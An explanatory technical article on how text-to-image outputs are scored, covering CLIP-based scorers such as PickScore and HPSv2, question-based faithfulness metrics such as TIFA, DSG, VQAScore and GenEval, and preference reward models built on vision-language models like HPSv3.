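# Replacing CLIP-based image scorers with vision-language reward models

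## What image scorers do and how CLIP-based ones work

An image scorer is a model that rates pictures made by an image generator. It usually takes a picture and the text prompt used to generate it, and returns a number. Some newer scorers return a choice between two pictures, or a written judgement. Developers use scorers because human raters are too slow and expensive to look at every picture. In the early 2020s most scorers relied on CLIP, a model that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and compares the lists. Many newer ones rely on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text.

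### Ranking, selecting and fine-tuning

Developers can rank generators by running them on the same prompts and comparing the scores of the resulting pictures. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, tested how well such rankings agree with people's. They used 14,000 choices that users of a web application had made between pictures from 45 generator configurations, and computed Elo ratings (the system used for chess players) from the users' choices and from each scorer's. The ratings from PickScore, a scorer they had trained, had a correlation of 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.31 for those from unmodified CLIP. They also tested Fréchet Inception Distance, the older standard metric, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs and ignores the prompt. On nine configurations, its correlation with human judgement was −0.90,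 meaning that its ranking was nearly the reverse of people's.

Best-of-n selection means generating n pictures for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues did this with n = 100, using five random starting points and 20 prompt templates that wrap the user's words in phrases such as "award-winning". Human annotators preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's choice in 71.3% of cases, and to a single picture from the unaltered prompt in 71.4%. PickScore's choice beat a random templated picture even more often (82.0%), so the templates did not account for the improvement.

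Selection leaves the generator unchanged and requires generating n pictures for every one kept. Fine-tuning changes the generator so that it produces high-scoring pictures on the first attempt. A scorer used as the objective for either is called a reward model. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used reward backpropagation, which computes how the picture would have to change for the score to rise and passes that gradient back through the picture into the generator's weights. The generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it gradually, here in 40 steps. Scores of half-finished pictures carried little information before step 15 and reliably separated good from bad after about step 30, so *ImageReward* applied the gradient at a random step between 30 and 40. The alternative, policy-gradient fine-tuning, needs only the scores of finished samples, with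 no gradient from the scorer, and makes the high-scoring samples more likely.

Scoring errors matter more in some of these uses than in others. When a ranking is based on average scores over thousands of pictures, random errors largely cancel out. Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring picture, so one that the scorer overrates has a good chance of being chosen. Fine-tuning keeps producing overrated pictures as long as the score rises.

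### CLIP and CLIPScore

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, paired with their accompanying text. CLIP has two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a single vector, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, each vector has 512 numbers. Each encoder processes its input without access to the other's, and the model compares the picture with the text only at the end, using the two finished vectors.

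The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In contrastive training, the model computes all N × N cosines between a batch of N pictures and their N captions, and training raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers the rest. The loss is the average of two cross-entropies, one for matching each picture to its caption among all the captions in the batch and one for matching each caption to its picture among all the pictures. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which makes over a billion pairings per batch. Before the softmax, they multiplied the cosines by a learned factor, the temperature parameter, which they capped at 100.

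Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a metric without any further training. For a text embedding c and an image embedding v,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

A toy case with two-number embeddings shows the arithmetic. Let the prompt have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), picture A (0.96, −0.28) and picture B (0.936, −0.352). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product:

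- Picture A: 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.352, and CLIPScore = 2.5 × 0.352 = 0.88.
- Picture B: 0.6 × 0.936 − 0.8 × 0.352 = 0.28, and CLIPScore = 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70.

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues generally observed cosines between about 0 and 0.4, which the factor stretches to roughly 0 to 1, though in theory the score can reach 2.5 (*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025). They designed the metric to judge captions written for a given photograph, but users of image generators adopted it to judge pictures made for a given text.

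### Learning from preference pairs

A high cosine means that picture and text go together. It does not mean that people like the picture, and a dull or malformed dog may match "a dog" as well as a handsome one does. Developers therefore collect preference pairs: two images made from one prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. To learn from them they need a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

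P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two pictures have cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 with the prompt, multiplying by 100, the top of CLIP's temperature range, gives scores of 28 and 27. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that people prefer the first picture. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if people chose the first picture and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case the update changes the scores more and in the opposite direction. On the CLIPScore scale, the same two pictures score 0.70 and 0.675, a difference that looks negligible.

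The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would not change it. Both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so the labels don't directly show whether a 28 for one prompt is as good as a 28 for another. Comparing generators on identical prompts is therefore safer than reading the scores as absolute grades.

Developers fitted such models to CLIP embeddings before the well-known scorers appeared. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind the image generator DALL·E 2, describes a linear model trained on 15,000 human comparisons to predict, from the image embeddings alone, which of two pictures a person would choose. The developers used it to reduce the amount of human evaluation needed while they tuned settings.

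### PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor

PickScore keeps CLIP's architecture unchanged. Its score is the dot product of the text and image embeddings times the temperature factor, and fine-tuning adjusts the encoders so that preferred pictures score higher. Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, and trained it on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users of their application. A user wrote a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The application replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The loss applies a softmax to the two scores, which for two items is the Bradley–Terry sigmoid. The target is 50/50 for a tie. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass through the data, and took less than an hour on eight A100 processors.

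Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore agreed with users 70.5% of the time, against 60.8% for unmodified CLIP-H and 68.0% for human annotators. These figures are closer to chance than they look, because random guessing would score 56.8% under a metric that gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie and a full point when both are. The researchers call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but they also note that the annotators were friends and colleagues who did not know what the original user had in mind.

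The dataset is still in use. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most recorded pairs, whereas PickScore gives an image the same score for every user.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a CLIP of the same size, ViT-H/14, to make HPSv2. It used the same loss and again trained for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, but on different data. Paid annotators ranked groups of four pictures from different generators, and some groups included a real photograph. ChatGPT had first removed style words, such as artists' names, from the prompts that came from users. Each ranking of four yields six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 training comparisons. Six pairs from one person's ranking carry less information than six separate judgements, so the total is not directly comparable with PickScore's. Another 153,000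 comparisons form the test set.

On that test set, HPSv2 picked the preferred image in 83.3% of pairs, PickScore in 79.8% and unmodified CLIP in 65.1%. Wu and colleagues chose HPSv2's training settings by accuracy on this same test set, which inflates its accuracy there. On the ImageReward test set, HPSv2 picked the preferred image in 65.7% of pairs and PickScore in 62.9%. HPSv2 scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, and they fall in a narrow range. On the "Animation" prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, scores for 20 generators ranged from 23.3 to 28.2.

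Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, a different image-and-text model from CLIP, though it often appears in lists of CLIP-based scorers. It combines the features of the picture and prompt through cross-attention, which lets one input's features draw on the other's before the score is computed. A small network then turns the combined features into a number. They trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, with 466 prompts held back for testing. A CLIP version trained on the same data reached 63.0% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the BLIP version.

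The LAION aesthetic predictor is simpler than any of these. It is a small network that predicts a rating from 1 to 10 from a CLIP image embedding. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that its creator, Christoph Schuhmann, trained it on three sets of rated pictures: AVA, from a photography competition website; SAC, which contains generated images; and LAION-Logos, added to improve its ratings of images with text in them. The predictor has no access to the prompt, so it doesn't penalize an attractive picture for failing to match it. On Pick-a-Pic it scored 56.8%, the same as chance. On the HPSv2 test set it scored 76.8%, well above unmodified CLIP, probably because that set mixes old and new generators whose pictures differ visibly in quality.

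| Scorer | Underlying model | Uses the prompt | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | yes | none |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14 | no | ratings from AVA, SAC and LAION-Logos |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | yes | 583,747 training examples |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | yes | 645,090 training comparisons |
| ImageReward | BLIP with cross-attention | yes | 136,892 pairs, test pairs included |

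### The bag-of-words weakness

All the CLIP-based scorers that use the prompt are limited by compressing the whole picture and the whole prompt into one vector each before comparing them. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) measured what this loses. (The title uses "vision-language models" in an older sense that includes CLIP.) Models had to choose between a picture's correct caption and one with the same words in swapped roles, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Chance was 50%. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases where the swap concerned attributes and 56% where it concerned spatial relations. It did better when a caption named the wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested captions with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore rated the true caption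 higher 87.2% of the time. CLIP registers which things a caption mentions far better than how those things relate, hence the comparison with a bag of words.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to contrastive training. Captions in a random batch rarely differ only in word order, so a model can match an image to its caption using only the objects mentioned. To test this, they shuffled the words in captions and, separately, rearranged pieces of the images. Most models still matched images to captions nearly as well as before.

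A single CLIP embedding can record which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings largely fails to use that information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings to identify, for example, the colour of the cube in a scene with two objects. On one synthetic dataset, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% from the text embedding, but the cosine between the two embeddings picked the correct caption over one with swapped attributes only 56% of the time. Applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings, trained on captions with swapped attributes, made part of the missing information usable in the comparison.

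That result covers the binding of attributes to objects. The evidence is thinner for position and number. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP's text encoder struggled with spatial and numerical reasoning, but did not test either themselves. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows why it is hard for a single cosine to reflect all of these properties. Two pictures of the same objects should have similar embeddings because they share content, but the embeddings must still differ if the objects are in different places or have swapped colours. Preference training adds little pressure to capture these differences, since annotators see two pictures for one prompt and often choose on looks. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, compared with CLIP-H, sometimes favoured the more attractive picture over the more faithful one.

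### What a vision-language model does differently

A VLM's image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, most of which correspond to a region of the picture. These enter the language model alongside the prompt's tokens, and the attention layers repeatedly combine the two, so when the model processes "blue" in "a blue square", it can use information from the region containing the square. Some VLMs take their image encoder from CLIP, but they keep the separate regional vectors, which CLIP merges into a single embedding before comparing it with the text.

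A scorer has to yield a judgement, and there are three ways to get one from a language model, which produces text. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) sorts existing scorers along these lines.

1. **An added output layer.** The developer replaces the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small layer that maps the model's internal state to a number. Training can then use the Bradley–Terry loss exactly as for PickScore. HPSv3 works this way.

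2. **The probability of an answer token.** The developer asks a question and reads the probabilities of the possible answers without letting the model write anything. Hong and colleagues ask whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and take p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)) as the score. With p(yes) = 0.2 and p(no) = 0.6 the picture gets 0.75. Rating words or digits can replace yes and no: ArtiMuse, an aesthetic scorer that *AesRM* (2026) describes, averages over the probabilities of all its rating tokens, so that 20% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 would give 4.1.

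3. **Written text.** The model writes a grade or names the better of two pictures, with or without reasons, and a program extracts the verdict. UnifiedReward writes its scores. A scorer of this kind, a generative judge, may need no preference training at all; *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) describes the use of large general-purpose models as judges without fine-tuning.

The choice matters most for fine-tuning. An output layer and a token probability are both smooth functions of the input, so a gradient can in principle flow back from the score to the picture. Written text consists of discrete words, which often makes passing gradients through it impractical (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, 2026). A generative judge therefore fits policy-gradient methods, which need only the score.

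By year: ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (2023); VQAScore (2024); UnifiedReward and HPSv3 (2025); ArtifactReward and DiNa-LRM (2026).

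## Checking an image against its prompt by asking questions

The first VLM-based replacements for CLIPScore measure how well an image follows its prompt (called faithfulness or alignment), rather than whether people like the image. They ask a visual question-answering (VQA) model questions about the image instead of comparing image and prompt embeddings. Some methods break the prompt into many small questions, and others ask one question about the whole prompt.

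The prompt "three red apples and a blue bowl" has two objects, two colours and a count. Suppose a generator returns three red apples on a blue tablecloth, with no bowl. Nearly every word of the prompt matches something in the picture, so CLIPScore may well rate it highly. Scores from question-based methods depend on how they split the prompt and how they treat the missing bowl.

### TIFA: many questions, counted equally

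Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had a language model write the questions. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt, here "three", "red", "apples", "blue" and "bowl". For each it writes a question that a faithful picture should answer with yes ("are there three apples?") and a multiple-choice question with the element as its answer ("how many apples are there?").
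2. UnifiedQA, a text-only model, answers the same questions from the prompt alone. Questions on which it disagrees with GPT-3 drop out.
3. A VQA model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the number of answers that match the expected ones, divided by the number of questions.

An image can score high even when it lacks one of the two objects in its prompt. Suppose all ten questions about the apples and the bowl pass the filter, but the image has no bowl. The VQA model gives the expected answers to the six questions about the apples, but not to "is there a bowl?" or the multiple-choice question about the container. It may still answer "yes" to "is the bowl blue?" and "blue" to "what colour is the bowl?", because the tablecloth is blue. The score is then 8/10 = 0.8.

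Hu and colleagues asked annotators to rate, from 1 to 5, how well 800 pictures from five generators matched their text prompts. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA's correlation depended on the VQA model, ranging from 0.49 to 0.60 across the five they tried.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph: skipping questions that make no sense

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) aims to remove answers about things that are not in the picture, as well as duplicate questions. When experts examined TIFA's questions for 30 prompts, 78.5% were about a single fact and only 65.4% were unique. Duplicates give some parts of the prompt more weight than others.

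The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into atomic propositions. A language model first turns the prompt into tuples, with one item for an object, two for an attribute and its object, and three for a relation between two objects. It then writes one yes/no question per tuple and lists which questions depend on which. If the answer to a question is no, the program skips the questions that depend on it.

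| Question | Depends on | Answer for the apple picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | none | yes |
| 2. Is there a bowl? | none | no |
| 3. Are there three apples? | 1 | yes |
| 4. Are the apples red? | 1 | yes |
| 5. Is the bowl blue? | 2 | skipped |

The skipped question counts as failed, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the dependency rule, a mistaken yes to question 5 would raise it to 0.8.

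On the same 30 prompts, 96.5% of DSG's questions were about a single fact and 97.5% were unique. The questions covered every fact that human annotators had listed. These figures describe only the questions, which can still be answered incorrectly.

### VQAScore: the probability of "yes"

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, dropped the decomposition. They inserted the whole prompt into one question and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score:

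VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

For the apple picture, the question is whether the figure shows "three red apples and a blue bowl". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.15. The method needs no question generator and produces a continuous score, but the score doesn't indicate that the bowl is missing.

This method works with any VQA model that exposes its answer probabilities. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, because in common models such as LLaVA-1.5 the image tokens come before the question, so the question cannot influence them. In CLIP-FlanT5, the image and the question influence each other before the model produces an answer.

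VQAScore did much better than CLIPScore in the original tests. On DrawBench, a set of prompts for testing image generators, VQAScore reached an AUROC of 85.3% and CLIPScore 49.1%. AUROC is the probability that a picture people judged correct scores higher than one they judged incorrect, so chance is 50%. Each item in Winoground has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a method passes only if it matches both captions and both pictures correctly. VQAScore passed 46.0% of items and CLIPScore 7.8%, while guessing would pass 16.7% and people passed 85.5%.

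VQAScore also beat the decomposing methods on Winoground when the same CLIP-FlanT5 answered the questions. TIFA passed 16.0% of the examples and DSG passed 9.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to nonsensical questions. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG asked "is the someone talking on the phone?", and the answer is yes for both pictures. Ties probably contributed too, because a handful of yes/no answers often gives two pictures the same score, and Winoground counts a tie as a failure.

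By late 2025 the gap had closed. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on pictures from eight generators, using a newer VQA model, Qwen3-VL-8B. VQAScore reached an AUROC of 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The paper's own method, which asks one question per element and keeps the probabilities, reached 94.5%. The prompts come from templates such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", which are easy to split into parts, so the result doesn't settle which approach is better for sentences like the one about the phone.

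The VQA model used in the formula has become more outdated than the formula. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that the original model, CLIP-FlanT5, separated generators less well than GPT-4o, though the two showed similar trends. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people on generators older than itself and progressively less well on newer ones. A VQAScore is therefore comparable only with others from the same VQA model, and an old model may misjudge new generators. Developers also continue to train specialised replacements. *DynEval* (2026) reports that its own evaluator, DynEval-4B, correlates better overall with human judgement than existing evaluators across 11 benchmarks.

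### GenEval and its drift from human judgement

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks images against their prompts with an object detector instead of a VQA model. Its 553 short prompts cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and which object has which colour. The detector, trained on the labelled photographs in COCO, finds and outlines the objects in a picture. The program then counts the objects, works out their positions from the coordinates of their bounding boxes, and uses CLIP to name each object's colour after masking the background. GenEval has no prompts that combine a count with two colours, but the same procedure would fail the apple picture if the detector found no bowl.

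GenEval checks objects' positions by comparing their bounding boxes, a method that inevitably causes some errors. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two boxes overlap too much. Even so, GenEval's results matched human judgments on 83% of pictures when it came out.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether this still held by collecting 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022), GenEval reported 44.8% correct and human annotators 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025), GenEval reported 75.4% and human annotators 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. Papers often claim progress based on differences of 2 or 3 points. The detector was trained on photographs that usually show a dining table from above with chairs or people around it, and it misclassified a newer generator's plain table as a bench.

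The drift also changes rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored below Qwen-Image (81.4%) and Bagel (78.8%) on GenEval, but came first when people judged the pictures, ahead of Qwen-Image (92.4%) and Bagel (87.7%). With longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of pictures correct for each of the four newest generators, which makes those generators hard to tell apart.

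*EPIC* (2026), which proposes a method for making generators follow prompts with several parts, supports the same conclusion. Of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 judged that 190 (83.7%) met the prompt. However, this audit used one model to check another's results, and it left out the pictures that GenEval had passed. GenEval is still in use. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results from GenEval's official detector, alongside the accuracy of dependent questions on another benchmark.

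GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 elements each, where an element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. Templates produce both the prompts and the questions, which avoids the errors a language model could make in writing the questions. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages the probabilities that the VQA model gives to the correct answers. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are right, and the geometric mean estimates whether the image matches the whole prompt.

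If the correct answers for the apple prompt's five elements get probabilities of 0.95 (apples), 0.95 (red), 0.9 (three), 0.05 (bowl) and 0.3 (blue), the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.41. The geometric mean penalises the missing bowl more, but not as much as a person who counts the whole picture as wrong. The penalty also weakens as prompts get longer. With nine elements at 1 and one at 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.63. This helps to explain why the scores are higher than people's judgments. People judged 31.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures fully correct, while the geometric version of Soft-TIFA gave 44.6%. That version ranks the generators largely as people do, so it is safer for comparing them than for estimating how often one succeeds.

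### UniGenBench and Arena-T2I Hard

Two other recent benchmarks use large general-purpose models to check more demanding prompts. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with 1 to 5 test points each. A test point is a stated requirement with a short description of what the picture must show. For the apple prompt, the test points might cover the number of apples and the colours of the two objects. Each test point belongs to one of 10 dimensions, most of which are divided further, for 27 sub-dimensions in all. Some sub-dimensions cover facial expressions, contact between figures, negation and what a pronoun refers to.

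Gemini 2.5 Pro helped construct the benchmark and judges each test point. Wang and colleagues found that strong generators did well on style and world knowledge but much worse on logical reasoning, such as prompts that involve cause or contrast. Gemini is a closed model, so its owner can change or withdraw it, after which nobody can reproduce the scores. Kamath and colleagues raise the same concern about GPT-4o.

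*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 310 long prompts from a public website where users submit prompts and vote on the resulting pictures. The prompts average about 430 words. One specifies a woman's tattoo, including its wording and which collarbone it is on, and two pupils in each eye. Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into an average of about 30 yes/no questions, some of which depend on others, much as in DSG, and a VLM answers them. If a question fails, every question that depends on it scores zero without another call to the VLM.

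The best of 11 commercial generators satisfied 85.5% of the questions, and the worst satisfied 52.3%. The same generators scored between 84% and 95% on DSG's own prompts and between 89% and 97% on DPG-Bench, an earlier benchmark with prompts of about 70 words. A generator's popularity with users poorly predicted how faithfully it followed prompts. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the public website but fourth on this benchmark, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on the website but tenth on the benchmark.

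### Wrong questions and wrong answers

Decomposing a prompt can produce bad questions. Cho and colleagues describe a prompt about giraffes gathered "in their enclosure", from which DSG derived a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes, which can't be judged from a picture. Ban and colleagues tested how much the choice of question writer matters by having GPT-5.4 decompose the same 310 prompts. The 11 generators' average scores had a correlation of 0.991 between the two versions, and no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. For single prompts, the correlation averaged only 0.67. Bad questions largely cancel out in a benchmark average, but they can change which picture a developer picks from several samples for one prompt.

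VQA models also give wrong answers to good questions. Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of TIFA's questions, and the VQA model they recommend matched the human answers 84.5% of the time. Newer models do better. Ban and colleagues had a person label 1,810 questions, of which Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.0% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%.

The models tend to err by answering yes. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was no. Some recent models still have this problem. In the test by Ban and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 99% of the questions whose correct answer was yes but only 49% of those whose correct answer was no. A scorer that counts yes answers will therefore give a picture points for many things it doesn't contain.

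Ranking pictures by the probability of yes is less affected by this bias. Even if the probability is too high for every picture, they are still ranked correctly as long as it is higher for the correct ones. Kamath and colleagues obtained their high AUROC figures with a smaller model from the same Qwen3-VL family. But a model strongly biased towards yes may give probabilities close to 1 for most pictures, such as 0.97 for a flawed one and 0.99 for a correct one. Differences that small leave little margin for error in best-of-n selection. Direct measurements of how often this happens are hard to find.

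### The checklist as a training reward

Ban and colleagues also used their checklist to fine-tune two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Qwen3.5-27B answered the questions, and the reward was the share of yes answers after applying the dependency rule. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a policy-gradient method that compares each picture's reward with those of other pictures made from the same prompt.

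Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 8% but did not raise its scores from PickScore or HPSv3. Training it on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered its checklist score by about 14%. Faithfulness to the prompt and the qualities that preference scorers reward are evidently different targets, and training on one does not improve the other.

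The researchers therefore combined the checklist with PickScore. The two rewards have different spreads, so the one that varies more would dominate a simple sum. To prevent this, they subtracted the group's mean from each reward and divided by its standard deviation before adding the two. On FLUX.1-dev, the combination raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, while the checklist alone had raised its own score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

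The table gives the share of Arena-T2I Hard questions that each fine-tuned generator satisfied, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. UnifiedReward 2.0 appears here only as part of the four-scorer combination, so its value as a reward on its own is still unknown.

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% |
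| ImageReward | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward 2.0 | 32.2% | 46.1% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 40.5% | 52.9% |

This test favours the checklist because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions for both training and testing. Human votes are better evidence. In 1,899 comparisons of pictures from the Stable Diffusion versions, people preferred the version trained on both the checklist and PickScore 64.1% of the time overall, but only 56.2% of the time against the version trained on PickScore alone and 55.9% against the original generator. The comparisons did not include a version trained on the checklist alone.

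The same votes suggest that a checklist measures little about how an image looks. The generator trained on ImageReward satisfied slightly more questions than the original Stable Diffusion, 33.1% against 32.8%. But when people compared each with the version trained on the checklist and PickScore, they rejected the ImageReward version's picture 95.5% of the time and the original's 55.9%. The prompts for the votes were easier than the benchmark's, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that VQAScore does not evaluate aesthetics.

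Ban and colleagues also tried replacing PickScore with a second checklist on lighting, composition and rendering. This took roughly ten times the computation, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred the result 1.7 points less often than the original combination. Removing the dependency rule had a larger effect, with the trained generator winning only 45.8% of comparisons with the full method, where 50% would mean no difference.

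## Training a preference scorer on a vision-language model

Developers train VLMs on preference pairs, much as they trained CLIP for PickScore and HPSv2, to predict which pictures people like and not only which ones follow the prompt. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built HPSv3, the successor to HPSv2, this way. They changed the data, the loss and the backbone (the pretrained network a scorer starts from) at once, so it takes some work to tell which change made the scorer more accurate.

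### Collecting the pairs

HPDv3, the dataset for HPSv3, has 1.08 million text-image pairs and 1.17 million comparisons. HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, has no pictures from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the real photographs in it are of low quality. Ma and colleagues kept the HPDv2 material and added to it from three sources:

- They ran HPDv2's prompts through newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3.
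- They gathered about 5 million real images from the internet and kept the 57,759 with the best aesthetic scores in their categories. A VLM wrote a caption for each photograph, and the generators used the captions as prompts.
- They collected 331,955 pictures that users had made with Midjourney, a commercial generator, along with the users' own choices among them.

The photographs mark the upper end of the quality range, so the scorer also learns from pictures that are better than most generators can produce. However, Ma and colleagues selected them with an aesthetic predictor. They found that the open-source predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained their own on 20,000 annotated images. The top of HPDv3's quality range therefore depends partly on another scorer. The photographs also have an advantage in matching their prompts, because the VLM wrote those prompts to describe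 them.

Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for the Midjourney pictures. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Annotators were told to base their overall preference on detail and artistry as well as the match with the prompt. Nearly nine in ten annotators were between 18 and 40.

Agreement among HPDv3's annotators averaged 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2. The qualifying test may explain part of the increase, but some pairs are also easier to judge, because HPDv3 pairs photographs and images from recent generators with images from models as old as Stable Diffusion 1.1. Unmodified CLIP still picks the preferred image in only 48.6% of HPDv3's test pairs, about the same as guessing.

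For training, Ma and colleagues kept only annotated pairs with a confidence above 95%. This confidence isn't simply the share of annotators who agreed. In one published example, 8 of 9 agreed and the confidence was 98%. The filter removes doubtful labels, but it also removes close calls, which are common in best-of-n selection, where all the pictures come from one generator.

The paper also reports 1.5 million training pairs, which is more than HPDv3 contains. They include 652,000 new comparisons, 250,000 pairs filtered from HPDv2 and 150,000 Midjourney choices. The remaining 470,000 come from outside HPDv3, with 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward's dataset. HPSv3's results on the Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward test sets therefore don't show how it handles unfamiliar kinds of data. The licence restricts both the dataset and the model to non-commercial use.

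### Turning a VLM into a scorer

HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with about 7 billion parameters, as its backbone and adds a small network as the output layer. Ma and colleagues trained all the weights, including the VLM's own, for two passes through the data in batches of 384 pairs, or about 8,000 steps. They used 48 A800 GPUs, compared with eight A100s for PickScore. They shrank the pictures to 448 × 448 pixels, so small defects in a 1024-pixel picture may disappear before the model processes it.

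Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, also prefer to get the score from an added layer rather than from an answer token, which is the method VQAScore uses. The answer-token method needs a suitable rating word for each task and often a long instruction, which adds computation to every score. Training it usually requires a correct word for every picture, such as "good" or "bad". Preference pairs don't supply these words, because both pictures in a pair may be good.

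Developers can train an answer-token scorer on preference pairs without grading either picture. Its score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as the model's answer to a question about the picture, and developers can apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the log-odds of the two pictures. The model computes these log-odds as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state, which is also how a single added layer computes a score. The answer-token weights start with what the model learned about "yes" and "no" in pretraining, while an added layer starts from scratch. An answer-token scorer can therefore give useful scores before preference training, and developers can change what it measures by rewording the question.

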